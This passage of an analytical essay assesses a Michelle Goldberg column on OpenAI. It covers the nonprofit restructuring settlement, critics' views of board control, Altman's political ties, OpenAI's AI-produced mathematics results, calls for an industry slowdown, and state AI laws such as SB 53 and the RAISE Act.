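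OpenAI argues that the charity has kept its power and gained a fortune. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have available to give away, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Delaware's governor said in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) that the settlement ensured that OpenAI "remains a non-profit". On the same day, Fortune (2025) described the result as "a more traditional for-profit corporation", so Goldberg's wording was not unusual.

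Critics reply that the nonprofit's power exists only on paper. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors fired Altman in 2023, which counts against Weissman's claim, but they lost. In January 2024, Public Citizen cited Altman's return as evidence that the for-profit side had "won", according to Tech Policy Press. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, the group said the restructuring deal entrenched the for-profit side's dominance.

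When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were meant to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general required a second separate director within a year, but as of April 2026 Kolter was still the only one. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement, according to LAist. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted a more independent safety committee. The California agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its special stock, though it must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

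Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the first plan, gave the most balanced assessment. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had extracted. It called the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

Goldberg is therefore right about the money. Investors' returns are no longer capped, and the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap in exchange for about a quarter of the shares. New investment has since reduced that stake to roughly 22.5 percent, and OpenAI has filed to sell shares to the public. But her sentence leaves out that the business was already for-profit and that a charity can still dismiss the company's directors. It might also suggest that Altman did this to get rich, but Common Dreams noted that a source told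 the Times he "does not have a significant stake" in the new company.

Her other charge, the alliance with Trump, had more support by December 2025 than when Altman pledged $1 million to the inauguration. On his second day in office, Trump announced Stargate, a venture by OpenAI and its partners to build an estimated $500 billion of AI infrastructure. In July the Defense Department gave OpenAI a $200 million contract, though three competitors got one too. The alliance was based on shared interests, and Altman has not treated it as exclusive. In 2026 The New Republic described him as giving OpenAI a makeover to woo Democrats.

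### Porn, shopping and mathematics

Goldberg's joke about ChatGPT's innovations was selective even in 2025. That year OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading programming contest for university students, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). She could fairly answer that a contest win does little for the public, and that OpenAI itself chose to promote erotica and shopping. Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, lost her job after objecting that the company had too few guardrails to keep adult content from teenagers, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied.

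The joke has aged badly, because OpenAI has since produced the sort of wonder that Altman promised and Goldberg doubted, though not space colonisation. In October 2026 the company released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI. On 4 December it published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the study of shape. The conjecture was that any space that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the standard one continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

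Ross Douthat, a conservative colleague of Goldberg's at the Times, criticized this kind of doubt in *The left need sharper AI politics*, a 2026 column that does not name her. He wrote that the left showed a "dismissiveness of AI capacity" that made less and less sense as the technology sped ahead, often along with warnings that fascists and plutocrats would use these supposedly useless tools to oppress everyone. He wanted the left to decide what it was asking for, such as protecting human jobs or taxing AI's profits to pay everyone an income.

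The complaint fits Goldberg's joke but not her column as a whole. Someone who compares AI to the nuclear bomb and expects it to take more jobs doesn't think it is useless. But her claims conflict, since a technology with little to offer beyond porn and shopping would not threaten many jobs. Douthat's point about the missing agenda is stronger, because Goldberg reports what DeSantis and Sanders propose but endorses no policy herself. He also says he is grateful that progressives often dismiss AI in defence of human exceptionalism, and her worry about the "basic humanity of the arts" is an example.

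More capable AI does not necessarily weaken her case either. She was asking what the public gets in exchange for the damage, and AI that can do a mathematician's job may add to that damage. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 percent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months, and nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's October release.

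### Racing and slowing down

Altman has supplied much of the evidence that AI's creators knew the danger. In 2015 he chose the Manhattan Project as his model, and in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalled this history after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and Altman asked the public for calm.

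In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Altman's support fits quite well with Goldberg's claim that the creators were desperate to beat competitors, because a company that fears falling behind has good reason to want a limit that also binds its rivals. Endorsing a slowdown also commits a company to little until somebody enforces it. His support is hard to reconcile, however, with the view that he would race no matter what others did.

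Altman had not become pessimistic about AI. Soon afterwards he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of its benefits, a remark quoted in Aronoff's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* (2026). Someone can hold that view and still want slower progress. But his support for a slowdown is in tension with his email to Musk, which justified starting a new AI project by saying that nobody could stop the technology. Slowing AI is easier than stopping it, but if a few companies can agree to slow it, its development was never quite as uncontrollable as he implied.

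### Is Altman a distraction?

Kate Aronoff objects to the focus on Altman himself. Her article also ran under the title *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*. According to its summary, technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) had made a similar point about The New Yorker's profile of Altman, arguing that the industry would go on demanding scale and speed whoever was in charge.

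This criticism mostly does not apply to Goldberg, since ten of her 13 paragraphs do not mention Altman and her main question is which party will restrain the industry. It does apply to her line that Altman restructured OpenAI. She described a year of bargaining between the company and two state governments as one man's broken promise, and left out that regulators had forced OpenAI to change course.

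Aronoff's argument also has a limit, because regulation often depends on whether executives tell the truth. In the California agreement, the attorney general states that he is "expressly and solely relying" on information that OpenAI has asserted to be accurate. Several of Altman's former colleagues have testified that he misled them, so his honesty matters in practice to anyone trying to enforce the agreement.

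### Does public hostility matter?

Goldberg wrote that AI divided both parties. Less than a year later, Michael Scherer of The Atlantic wrote that a sudden Democratic "revulsion toward Big Tech" had defined the 2026 midterm campaign, and that Trump's hostility to attempts to rein in AI had solidified the shift, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, described Altman as aware that he had become "public enemy number one" as opposition to data centres grew.

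Money has not always decided the outcome. The attorneys general made OpenAI drop its first plan, and states have kept regulating AI despite Trump's order. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But these laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which is far less than the restrictions Goldberg had in mind. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.
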